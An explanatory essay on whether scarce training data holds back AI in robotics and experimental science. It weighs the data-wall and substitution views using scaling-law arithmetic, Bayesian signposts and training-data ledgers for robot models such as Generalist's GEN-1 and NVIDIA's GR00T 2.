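# How to tell whether scarce data is holding back AI in robotics and the experimental sciences

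## The two views and what it means for data to be the limit

Most of the recent progress in artificial intelligence came from training neural networks on very large sets of examples. For language models the examples were text that people had already written and put online. Robots and many scientific models learn from recordings of physical tasks or measured results of experiments, which don't exist until somebody does the task or runs the experiment. Some researchers expect the resulting shortage of data to hold AI back in the physical world for a long time. Others expect video of people, simulation, transfer from other fields and better learning algorithms to make up for most of it.

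### How a robot learns from recordings

A robot policy is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into movements. Engineers usually train one by imitation, using examples taken from demonstrations, which are recordings of whole tasks. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that each example pairs the robot's state and camera images at one moment with the action that came next, typically a set of joint angles. The model predicts the action, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference between the predicted action and the real one.

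For years the usual way to make demonstrations was teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task while a computer logs the sensor readings and movements. The data fit the robot's body exactly. But every hour of data requires a robot and an operator, the operator often can't feel what the gripper touches, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recorded hours is useful for training. Collectors have therefore turned to hand-held grippers, sensor gloves and egocentric human video (first-person footage of people working with their hands). The newsletter Understanding AI describes a startup, Shift, that offered in May 2026 to clean New York apartments for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under their cap brims, and Shift planned to sell the footage to robotics companies. Such footage is easier to gather than teleoperated data, but it contains no motor commands.

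Simulation can, in principle, train robots without recordings. A virtual robot tries a task millions of times, and a program rewards its successes. Almost every company making humanoid robots teaches them to walk this way, according to Understanding AI. Handling objects is harder, partly because a virtual robot moving at random may never complete a task such as driving a nail, and so never earn a reward. In a 2017 experiment, researchers needed 50 hours of training and hand-designed partial rewards to teach a simulated robot to hammer. With 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours. Simulators also get friction and contact slightly wrong. The Allen Institute for AI recently generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation across 94,200 virtual environments, and the resulting policy could put a real apple on a real plate. Its researchers left cloth, rope and peg-in-hole insertion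 as open problems.

Developers now combine these materials in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model general skills from a large mixed dataset, and post-training adapts it to a particular robot or task. *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026) gives rough sizes for the parts of a 2026 training mix: a few million hours of egocentric video, a few hundred thousand hours from hand-held grippers, tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation, and, for a polished demo, a few hours of high-quality demonstrations on the exact robot.

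### Scaling laws, and why text came ready-made

A scaling law is a regularity that researchers find by experiment: a model's error falls along a smooth curve as its training data, size or computing power grows. For data the curve often has the form

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error on examples held back from training, D is the size of the dataset, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Each doubling of D multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^−α. Suppose α is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. Then doubling the data cuts the error by about 7%, and halving the error takes roughly a thousand times as much data. A developer who relies on such a curve can predict the gain from the next purchase, but needs a supply that grows by multiples.

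Text offered that kind of supply. Potter reports that GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that today's biggest models learn from tens of trillions. Potter also cites the research group Epoch AI, which put the stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens in 2024. Text also comes with its own answers, since the model learns by predicting what the writer wrote next, and one passage yields many examples.

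Nothing comparable exists for robots. According to Understanding AI, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks holds 3,500 hours. The experimental sciences have the same problem. Scientific models train on public archives of past results, but the yield of an untried reaction isn't recorded anywhere, so a laboratory has to run the reaction to find out.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, who published it in an editorial in *Science Robotics* in August 2025. The longer version, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), credits the conversion behind the estimate to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models.

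On a podcast, Automated's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), Goldberg explains the conversion, which expresses all the data in hours of human or robot time. Physical Intelligence had collected 10,000 hours of teleoperated data, which is about a year around the clock. He estimates that a person would need 1.2 billion hours, or about 120,000 years, to get through the training data of a large vision-language model, at perhaps two hours per book. Dividing the second number of hours by the first and rounding down gives a gap of 100,000 times.

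This estimate assumes that reading a book takes two hours, which is fast, and a slower reader would widen the gap. It also counts an hour of reading the same as an hour of folding towels, and assumes that a general-purpose robot needs about as much data as a vision-language model. Goldberg suspects it needs much more, as he said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). In that interview the 100,000 years cover text alone, while in the editorial they cover text and images, so the figure is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

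The 100,000 figure is a ratio between two datasets at one date. The abstract of a talk Goldberg gave at MIT, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025), describes it as a gap of "100,000x". The editorial converts the ratio into a waiting time "at current data-collection rates", but this doesn't work because Physical Intelligence collected its year of data in less than a year, and other companies soon collected faster. By November 2025 one startup reported 10,000 new hours every week. At that pace, collecting 1.2 billion hours would take some 2,300 years, but if the pace doubled annually, it would take about eleven. The wait depends on how fast collection grows, which the ratio doesn't measure. Goldberg himself called the comparison "somewhat naive" on Automated and does not believe it will take 100,000 years.

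The ratio also depends heavily on the unit. In a remark quoted in Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said the company's robot data was one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets for multimodal models. That gap is at least a thousand times smaller than Goldberg's. Wing VC also cautions that thirty video frames of a gripper moving slowly towards a cup carry far less information than thirty tokens of text, which supports Goldberg's view.

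In It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton repeated the calculation with the remedies included. He set the target at 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for the language model Llama 2, and assumed a robot produces ten useful tokens a second. One robot running nonstop would need more than 6,000 years, which he raised to 70,000 to allow for downtime and wasted footage. He then divided by 1,000 for the number of robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, and got 0.7 years, at a cost of around a billion dollars.

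Paxton acknowledges that the two factors of ten multiply only if simulation and video teach different things. If both mostly teach a robot what objects look like and where to reach, and neither teaches what happens when the gripper makes contact, only one factor of ten counts and the answer is seven years. If neither helps, the answer is seventy years. So the disagreement over the size of the gap is largely about how much robot data an hour of other data can replace.

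### The debate in *Science Robotics*

The editorial was published with *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), a write-up of a debate that Goldberg moderated that May at the field's largest conference. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (Grassmann, 2025) reports that the organisers assigned the sides and that the six speakers moved towards their own opinions as the session went on. In the opening speeches, the speakers were therefore arguing for their assigned sides, which were not necessarily their own views.

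Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, made the main case for data. Rus argued that physics gives clean equations in a controlled setting, but nobody can work out from first principles how to fold laundry or work beside a person. Tedrake said his laboratory had trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples. As the set of demonstrations grew across many tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, an ability engineers previously had to program by hand. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports both arguments. The apple result is only one laboratory's account, given on stage, but it is the kind of behaviour that made scaling persuasive for language models.

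Against them, Aude Billard of EPFL argued that physical tasks vary endlessly while real-world data remain scarce and simulation remains limited. According to Grassmann's notes, she also argued that another recording helps only if it contains something new, so collecting in bulk is wasteful. Frank Park of Seoul National University argued that a policy that handles more than 99 per cent of situations can still fail catastrophically in the rest, as self-driving cars have. He would build the known laws of motion and force into the system rather than have it learn them from examples.

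The debate was about whether data or hand-built models will advance robotics, which is a different question from whether a shortage of data is the obstacle. Rus wants larger datasets gathered on many kinds of robot, which makes sense only if current ones are too small. Billard thinks data are too scarce to rely on. Both could accept that there is a shortage, but they disagree about the remedy.

### Two views, and a third way out

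According to the data-wall view, a shortage of data limits progress in physical domains because nobody can produce the data fast enough or cheaply enough. It is a claim about pace. Goldberg, for example, is certain that humanoid robots will come into general use, but in 2025 he doubted that this would happen within two, five or even ten years. He made the same case in January 2026 in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

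The substitution view holds that other data, simulation, transfer or better algorithms can replace most, but not all, of the missing physical data. Jang once believed that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now thinks they can gain general ability from broad pretraining on data quite unlike the target robot's, then learn control from a small amount of real robot data. Companies already use such training mixes. He adds that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra have begun to do manipulation tasks competently without specialised robot training. A more speculative version of the view relies on an algorithm that no one has yet built. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the amount of data a task requires depends on the learning method, and that a method as efficient as a human learner would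 need no more practice than a human gets.

A shortage can also end because people produce more of what is scarce, and Levine's optimism depends on this. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he told Patel that robots will gather experience once they do useful work and will improve from it. He gave five years as his median estimate for a robot that can run a household. He still stresses collecting the right real-world data in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), so his optimism about dates does not imply that he believes in substitution. Goldberg recommends much the same loop, started with conventional engineering so that the first robots are good enough to sell. The loop is hard to start because robots need data before they can do paid work, which Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, described to Understanding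 AI as a chicken-and-egg problem.

The statement that seems to contradict Goldberg outright is also best read as a report of more data production. In November 2025, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a training set of 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, growing by the 10,000 hours a week mentioned above. The training set was 27 times the size of the dataset Goldberg had counted three months earlier, but the two counts do not cover quite the same thing. Goldberg counted hours of people steering robots, while Generalist, a startup that trains robot models, counted hours from "data collection devices and robots" together and did not give the split. Generalist also compared its dataset with other robotics datasets, whereas Goldberg's benchmark was 1.2 billion hours,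 about 4,400 times what Generalist had collected.

The same announcement from Generalist reports that performance kept improving as pretraining data grew, so the company cannot have meant that more data would be useless. It can fairly claim that a company with money and good logistics can now buy hours of data in bulk. Both companies also have a commercial interest here, Generalist in its dataset and Ambi Robotics in the data its machines collect at work.

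### When data is the binding limit

Data are the limit when spending more on them would help more than spending the same amount on anything else, and when their supply cannot grow as fast as the money offered for them. Both conditions must hold. Suppose a developer has spent S dollars on data at a steady price. Under the power law above, one more dollar lowers the error by about αL/S, which shrinks as S grows. If sellers can keep delivering at that price, developers will move money into data until another dollar does no more good there than in computing power or engineers' salaries. A high return on data therefore lasts only where buyers want more at the going price than sellers can deliver.

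If data is a binding limit, doubling the budget brings in much less than twice as much usable data. By that test, some familiar complaints about robot data are weaker evidence of a limit than they sound. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News, in the interview that The Robot Report carried, that eight hours of teleoperation yield just eight hours of data. That is true, but twice as many operators and robots would yield sixteen, so the data is expensive but its supply still grows in proportion to spending. A binding limit is more likely where the data requires a rare skill, access to thousands of different homes, or an experiment that takes months regardless of spending.

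### What kind of data is short

"More data" can mean greater quantity, better quality or wider coverage, a distinction Forethought credits to Herbie Bradley. Increasing quantity means adding examples like those already collected, such as more hours of handling the same shirts on the same table. Improving quality means collecting better examples of the same skills or removing clumsy attempts. Widening coverage means adding skills or knowledge that the dataset lacks altogether. One of Forethought's examples of missing coverage is a collection of finished financial models with no record of how anybody built them. Published science has a similar gap where the failed experiments should be.

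Goldberg's company, Ambi, shows how much the distinction matters. Its machines sorted over 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of robot data, far more than the one year that Goldberg gives as the largest dataset for training general robot models. He does not count those 22 years toward the 100,000. The data comes from robots picking up parcels, and a general-purpose robot needs variety in tasks, objects and surroundings. Physical Intelligence seems to have drawn the same lesson. A talk at AI Engineer (2025) describes a team, apparently Physical Intelligence's, that started from a public dataset filmed largely in static laboratory scenes, collected about 10,000 hours of successful episodes in tens of environments, and then spent six months extending the collection to hundreds of scenes. Generalist AI, which had the most hours to experiment on, found that quality and diversity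 mattered more than volume. The 100,000-year and 270,000-hour figures measure only the quantity of data.

Money may also help least with coverage. In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton, who has come to believe that data will eventually solve robotics, credits cheap collection hardware for the field's recent surge. But he expects human teleoperation to run out as a source of data, and robots to then collect their own.

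A final distinction is between found data, which exist for some other reason, as internet text and public scientific archives do, and purpose-collected data, which someone paid for as training material. Shift's cleaning videos are purpose-collected even though no robot appears in them. Purpose-collected data grow gradually with spending, while found data can become usable all at once, when someone works out how to use them. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's figure, and a good deal of it shows hands at work. He judged in 2025 that recovering precise three-dimensional motion from it would stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. If he is wrong about that, or if robots can learn from video without precise motion, a third of his gap could close without any new recording.

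## Choosing observations that tell the two views apart

Much of the evidence in this debate fits both views. For example, Shift may film apartment cleaners because robot data are scarce, or because video of people can replace robot data, so the filming doesn't favor either view. A useful observation is likely if one view is true and unlikely if the other is. Such an observation is called a signpost when someone specifies it in advance.

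Richards Heuer called this property diagnosticity in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts. His example is a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause fever.

In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. For each piece of evidence, the analyst asks how probable it would be under each hypothesis, and deletes it if it would be about equally probable under all of them. Most people instead pick a favourite hypothesis and look for support, which is easy to find because a long list of facts will fit almost any reasonable hypothesis. Heuer also suggests marking any evidence that somebody had a reason to fake or manipulate. This applies to robot videos, because companies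 choose which attempts to publish.

### Predictions that can fail

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) states the usual form of the data-wall view, that gathering robot data at scale is expensive and slow, which creates a significant bottleneck. That may well be true, but robot data will probably always cost something, so the claim is hard to refute. Goldberg made a more testable claim when he called simulation "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. A policy trained only in simulation that could thread real rope and fit real pegs, day after day, would be evidence against it. But he set no date, and useful general-purpose robots could arrive without refuting him if working robots gather their own data, as he recommends.

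The substitution view has its own escape, which is that the algorithm that will replace the missing data is always still to come.

In *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, Rodrik (2013) addresses the same difficulty with rival theories of why a country is poor. He starts from a model and works out what the evidence must show if that model is the relevant one. Here, the data-wall view implies that a developer who cuts robot hours will lose performance that cheaper data can't restore, and that the price of the missing data won't fall much as orders grow. The substitution view implies that the developer can cut robot hours, add video or simulation, and still succeed at tasks the robot has never seen. Either prediction can be shown wrong within a year or two if it includes a number and a date.

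Heuer's first step is to list all the reasonable hypotheses. There are more than two here, because collectors may learn to make robot data cheaply, so evidence against one view doesn't necessarily support the other.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on diagnosticity. It is the probability of an observation under one view divided by its probability under the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

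odds after = odds before × P(observation | substitution) / P(observation | data wall)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reader starts at even odds between the substitution view and the data-wall view. The signpost is that a leading developer halves the robot hours in its training data within a year without losing performance. The reader gives this a probability of 0.6 if the substitution view is true and 0.3 if the data-wall view is true. The second number is well above zero because the developer might manage it by picking better robot data, without any substitution. If the signpost appears, it multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.3 = 2, making them 2 to 1 in favour of substitution, a probability of about 67 per cent.

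A year without the signpost is also evidence. The ratio is then 0.4/0.7, so the odds become 4 to 7 and the probability of substitution drops to about 36 per cent. People who follow robotics through announcements tend to miss this evidence, because non-events aren't announced.

An observation with a probability of 0.95 under one view and 0.90 under the other has a ratio of only 1.06, so seeing it barely helps tell the views apart. One with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02 has a ratio of 10, so seeing it would be very informative, although it probably won't appear under either view. A good list of signposts needs some observations of the second kind.

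All these probabilities are judgements, and sensible people will choose different ones, but writing them down shows where they disagree. If one person writes 0.6 and 0.3 and another writes 0.6 and 0.5, they disagree about how easily a developer could cut robot hours if data are the limit.

### Two signposts with one cause

Multiplying the ratios for two signposts is correct only if, under each view, seeing the first makes the second no more likely. In robotics that condition often fails. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the price of a hand-held gripper, which needs no robot, at a few hundred dollars. A single decision to switch to such grippers will lead a developer to report both a lower cost per demonstration and a smaller share of robot data in its training mix.

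The correct formula for two observations, A and B, is

P(A and B | view) = P(A | view) × P(B | A, view)

Suppose observations A and B each have the invented probabilities used above, 0.6 under the substitution view and 0.3 under the data-wall view. If they were independent, the pair would have a ratio of 0.36/0.09 = 4. If B always follows A, B adds nothing and the ratio stays at 2. In an intermediate case, B follows A with probability 0.9 under the substitution view and 0.8 under the data-wall view. The second ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the odds rise only from 2:1 to 2.25:1. Someone who treated four such reports as independent would reach odds of 16:1 from little more evidence than one report provides.

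People easily make this mistake. In experiments reported in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, participants who had to combine a lot of uncertain testimony in their heads overvalued or double-counted redundant testimony. A practical check is to ask how surprising the second signpost would be under each view to someone who already knew about the first. Some forecasters build this check into conditional trees, where each probability depends on the earlier answers.

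### Why a scaling law fits both views

Both sides can cite Generalist's report that its models kept improving as their pretraining data grew. Someone who believes in the data wall takes it to mean that robots need far more data than anyone has, while someone who believes in substitution may take it to mean that hours from cheap collection devices work. The steady gains show that data still matters, which neither side denies. They disagree about what the next increase in data will cost and how long it will take.

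The arithmetic shows how much depends on this. The power law described earlier makes the error proportional to D^(−a), where a is the exponent. To halve the error, a developer needs

D₂ / D₁ = 2^(1/a)

At a = 0.2 this is 2⁵, or 32 times the data. The amount depends heavily on the exponent. *WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports measured exponents of 0.15 to 0.21 for a simulated robot's action error. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports exponents from 0.06 to 0.72 for failure rates, depending on the task and its tolerance.

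Thirty-two times Generalist's 270,000 hours of data would be 8.6 million hours. Collecting that much would take sixteen years at its pace of 10,000 new hours a week, but about four if the weekly pace doubled every year, even though the scaling curve is the same in both cases.

Money works the same way. Suppose the total cost C of a dataset grows as D^k. When k is 1, every hour costs the same, and halving the error takes 32 times the money. When k is 2, doubling the budget buys only 41 per cent more data, as it might if collectors had run through the easy homes and the available experts. Halving the error then takes 32², or 1,024 times the money. When k is 0.5, because collectors get cheaper with practice, a little under six times the money is enough. In general the error falls as C^(−a/k), and the next dollar lowers an error of L by about

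(a/k) × L / C

A training experiment can measure a but not k, which has to come from what collectors charge as orders grow. The same calculation can include cheaper substitutes for robot data. If an hour of video replaced a tenth of an hour of robot data and cost a fiftieth as much as a full hour of robot data (again, invented numbers), a developer could buy the same improvement for a fifth of the price.

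The factor of 32 assumes that enough data could bring the error to zero and that the exponent is constant, and these assumptions may not hold for robot data. The scaling formula in *Physical AI* includes a floor, a level of error that no amount of data removes. If the error is 0.10 and the floor is 0.04, only 0.06 of the error can shrink. Halving the total to 0.05 means cutting that part from 0.06 to 0.01, which at a = 0.2 takes 6⁵, or nearly 7,800, times as much data. The exponent may also change with scale. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted curves to small models that predict the results of a robot's actions, then used the curves to forecast the error of larger ones. A formula whose exponent changed with scale gave forecasts two to three times more accurate than the ordinary power law did. That experiment varied computing power, not data, but it is a reason to distrust a long extrapolation.

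Lower error also doesn't guarantee a better robot. In tests by Yang and colleagues, going from 1,000 to 2,900 demonstrations per task cut one policy's action error by about a sixth but raised its success rate by only about one percentage point. The simulator makes its extra demonstrations by altering a fixed set of human ones, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the additions mostly repeated behaviour the policy had already seen. If they are right, the policy still lacked varied data even with nearly three times as many demonstrations.

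We also can't use these curves to estimate the benefit of putting robots to work. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe how policies improve before deployment, or how one attempt improves with more computation. They don't directly cover a robot that keeps learning on the job, which is the solution both Goldberg and Levine favour.

### Four signposts and their thresholds

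Four observations bear more directly on the dispute: the mix of data used to train a robot, the cost of a usable demonstration, whether models in the experimental sciences keep improving on a fixed set of experiments, and whether performance stalls while investment rises.

| Signpost | Data-wall view predicts | Substitution view predicts | Threshold fixed in advance | Rival explanation to rule out |
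|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix | Robot hours grow with the range of tasks | Robot hours shrink as other data grow | Robot hours fall by half between model generations, with no loss of success on unseen tasks (favours substitution) | Better-chosen robot data |
| Cost per demonstration | Price holds or rises as orders grow | Buyers need fewer robot demonstrations and switch to cheaper sources | Price per usable demonstration halves in two years while volume grows tenfold (counts against the data wall) | Easier tasks or lower quality |
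| Scientific models on fixed experiments | Accuracy levels off until laboratories run new experiments | Accuracy keeps rising through better methods, simulation or transfer | Error on newly run experiments falls by a quarter in two years with no new training measurements (favours substitution) | Test results that leaked into training, or an easier test |
| Stall despite investment | Performance levels off because money no longer brings in enough usable data | Performance keeps rising as developers turn to other data | Data spending doubles in 18 months, usable hours grow by less than a quarter, and success on a fixed test doesn't rise (favours the data wall) | Hardware, reliability or demand |

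The thresholds are judgement calls, and a reader may prefer stricter ones. Writing them down first matters more than how strict they are. In Heuer's last step, the analyst specifies in advance which events would change their mind, because this makes those events harder to explain away when they happen.

The training-mix threshold is set in robot hours, not as a share of the mix, because a developer can cut the robot share from 50 per cent to 5 per cent just by adding a lot of video that doesn't improve the robot. Meeting the cost threshold would be evidence against the data wall but weak evidence for substitution, since demonstrations may be cheaper only because collectors have become better at making them.

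The stall is the easiest observation to misread, and economists know the mistake well. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani (2021) report that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but incomes rose much less than expected. In many places pupils had learned little, and elsewhere the economy may have lacked something other than skills. Santos and Hani conclude that nobody can judge one input in isolation, because an input is the binding constraint only if it is scarcer than the inputs it has to work with. For a robot, the inputs that work alongside data include sensors, hands, computing power and the model itself.

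Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push pegs into holes. As the clearance between peg and hole approached a limit of 2.35 millimetres, the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate rose sharply. A developer working near that limit could spend more without improving performance, and might well blame a data wall. But the limit depended on the equipment, and rose to 3.85 millimetres without the camera on the robot's wrist.

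The limit also depended on the quality of the demonstrations. The original scripted program made small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98 per cent of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. A second program went straight in and succeeded only about half the time. When Xu and colleagues used only its successes as demonstrations, the limit improved to 1.27 millimetres, apparently because the direct movements were easier to imitate. In another task, rolling a ball to a target, a small network showed no reliable gain from more data, while a larger one improved along a smooth curve. These experiments were simulated, with one training run for each combination of tolerance and dataset size, so the exact figures may not carry over to real machines. But they still show that progress can stall because of a missing camera, demonstrations that are hard to imitate or a model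 that is too small.

Reliability and demand matter most when the evidence is about sales. Goldberg says Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators step in. A warehouse can tolerate that, but a family might not accept the same failure rate from a robot that carries hot soup. Such a robot could sell badly even if its makers had all the data they could use. The stall therefore counts as evidence only if it is measured by success on a fixed set of tasks, with robot sales as background at most.

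The data-wall view still has an unfair advantage, because a shortage of data is probably harder to disprove than to prove. Hausmann and Tapia, looking back on more than a decade of such diagnoses at Harvard, report that this is often true of a shortage of finance, and that finance has often had more attention than it deserved. Almost any robot would do better with more data, so a shortage is always a plausible excuse for a disappointing result. This is a reason to require the middle part of the stall threshold, evidence that spending rose and usable hours did not, before counting a stall in favour of the data-wall view.

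## Counting how much of a robot's training came from robots

The training-mix signpost depends on how many hours of robot data went into a finished policy, a total that developers seldom give. They describe pretraining separately from adaptation to a particular robot, and they may leave out the robot's own practice, so the reader has to add up the stages.

### A ledger with one row per stage

The top row of the ledger records the data used to train the oldest model in the chain, since many robot policies start from a model that learned to do something else, such as predict video. The rows below it cover pretraining on physical tasks, post-training, any practice by trial and error, and any separate model that helps the robot while it works. Each row lists the kind of data, the hours used in training, and whether the data was found or purpose-collected. The last entry records whether a real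 robot did the task in the test, and whether the task, the objects or the room were new to it.

Robot data can also enter a training set through its labels. Human video contains no motor commands, so developers often estimate them. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes doing this for an early version of NVIDIA's robot model with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action that led from one video frame to the next. NVIDIA then trained the robot model on the labelled video as if it came from additional kinds of robot. But an inverse dynamics model has to learn from recordings in which the action is known, and in robotics those usually come from robots. A dataset of human video may therefore depend on hours of robot recordings that don't appear in its description.

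Double counting is the opposite risk. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes an NVIDIA tool that turns human video into simulated robot demonstrations. A developer who listed the video and the simulations as separate sources would count the same human activity twice.

### GEN-1: half a million hours without a robot

Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026, five months after GEN-0, the model behind the claim that robotics was no longer limited by data. Its ledger looks like this:

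| Stage | Data | Hours | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None; training began from scratch | 0 | – |
| Pretraining | People wearing low-cost devices during millions of activities | Over 500,000, none from robots | Purpose-collected |
| Post-training | Robot data for the task in question | About 1 per task | Purpose-collected |
| Practice | The robot's own experience, plus human guidance | No separate figure | Purpose-collected |
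| Test | Real robots, on tasks they had just trained for | – | – |

The main results cover three tasks that the company chose: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. On average, a version of GEN-0 with no pretraining succeeded 19 per cent of the time, GEN-0 with pretraining 64 per cent and GEN-1 99 per cent. Without pretraining, the success rate ranged from 2 per cent on the vacuum cleaners to 42 per cent on the phones.

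The rise from 19 to 64 per cent is the more useful result for this debate because it comes from comparing the same model with and without pretraining. If the pretraining data really contained no robots, recordings of people more than tripled a robot's success rate. The figures don't show how much of the rise from 64 to 99 per cent came from data. GEN-1 had more data than GEN-0, but it also had more computing power, better algorithms, practice on the robot, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. Generalist prefers to call GEN-1 a system for this reason.

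Generalist also showed long runs without human intervention, including 86 T-shirts, 200 boxes and more than 1,800 packs of blocks. A policy that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would complete 200 boxes in a row only about 13 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), so either the robot folds boxes more reliably than that or the company picked a good run. Luck is a less likely explanation for the blocks, because a policy with a 99 per cent success rate would almost never complete 1,800 packs in a row.

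GEN-1 learns partly from experience, which is how it came to work faster than its demonstrations, and Generalist doesn't specify whether the "one hour" includes that practice. The hour also comes from the same tasks on which the company then measured success. The result is impressive because the robot's body and the task were both new to the pretrained model, but there is no separate score for an unfamiliar workplace. GEN-1 therefore passes the ledger's test for a real robot but only partly passes the test for a new setting.

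The company also says that some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99 per cent, and that some jobs would need still higher reliability or speed to be worth automating. It warns that users may not want a robot's improvised actions, such as reorganising misplaced items.

Box-folding speed supports the substitution view more than the success rates do. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 model took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. Generalist partly credits its wearable devices, because people wearing them move at a natural speed, whereas teleoperators are slowed by delays, poor visibility and having no sense of touch. If that is right, human recordings capture natural-speed movement that teleoperation data lacks.

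### Did GEN-0 really use no robots?

Generalist AI now states, in its GEN-1 announcement, that GEN-0's pretraining used no robot data either. This is hard to reconcile with the GEN-0 announcement, where the company included robots among its data sources.

Both statements could be true. The robots may have supplied only the data for post-training, or the company may have left the robots' hours out of the pretraining set. The statements may also define "robot" differently. Generalist mentions shipping thousands of "robot hands" to new regions to record unusual activities, and a robotic hand that a person wears or holds might not count as a robot. The April statement is more specific and probably correct. The difference could still matter, because if robots had produced only 2 per cent of GEN-0's 270,000 hours, that would be 5,400 hours, more than the largest open dataset of robots performing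 tasks.

When Generalist AI compared the two models directly, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific robot data, though only "in some tests". That is a large saving for five months. Comparing the success rates in the two announcements would exaggerate it to 550-fold, because the tasks were different. GEN-0 achieved its best rates, up to 99 per cent in some cases, with all of Generalist's more than 550 hours of task-specific data, while GEN-1 reached 99 per cent with about one hour.

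The saving has since grown, at least for easy tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports tests of ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The robot succeeded 59 per cent of the time with a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the model's short-term memory and no further training. Success rose to 83 per cent after ten small updates to the model, using five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations).

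A person can record those demonstrations without a robot, using a pair of hand-held grippers, and for some tasks a simulated robot is enough. The post-training row could therefore fall to zero robot hours. The pretraining row is less clear, because Generalist rules out simulation data for GEN-1.5 but doesn't repeat its earlier claim about robots. An hour on the real robot may still be necessary for reliable work, since 83 per cent is well below 99.

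### GR00T 2 and the million-hour corpus

NVIDIA took a different approach with GR00T 2, which it introduced on 9 November 2026. According to Docca, the company built the model on Cosmos, its family of models that learn to predict video, so the top row of the ledger is whatever Cosmos learned from. For the later stages, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易玉琴, 2026) gives NVIDIA's approximate hours, and the shares below are based on them.

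| Stage | Data | Hours | Share of pretraining hours | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | First-person human video | 403,000 | 92.3% | Purpose-collected for at least 100,000 hours |
| Pretraining | Demonstrations with hand-held grippers | 10,000 | 2.3% | Purpose-collected |
| Pretraining | Teleoperation | 23,500 | 5.4% | Purpose-collected |
| Post-training | Five robot demonstrations | Under 0.05 per task | – | Purpose-collected |

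GR00T 2 can use so much human video because it predicts both the robot's next movements and the next frames of the video. When a robot pushes a part into a slot, the model has to predict how the arm should move and what will happen when the part touches the edge. Video of a person doing the same job has no robot movements to predict, but it still shows what happens to the part.

Much of the video comes from a corpus called Human-1M. NVIDIA has released 100,000 of the corpus's one million hours, according to O'Shei (2026), *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. The recordings combine first-person video with head and hand tracking and written descriptions. NVIDIA offers the full set to the partners in its Cosmos Coalition, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026), so O'Shei's statement that the other 900,000 hours remain private is a little too strong.

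The size of the corpus is a poor guide to the size of the training set. Even if all of GR00T 2's human video came from Human-1M, the model used only about 40 per cent of that corpus. Still, the amount of human video used in training has risen about twentyfold since GR00T N1.7, an earlier version that NVIDIA trained on a little over 20,000 hours.

In NVIDIA's tests on 72 real-robot tasks, a task-progress score rose from 50 to 70 per cent as the researchers added human video. That is good evidence that the video helps a robot, but adding video doesn't test whether the model could do without its 23,500 hours of teleoperation.

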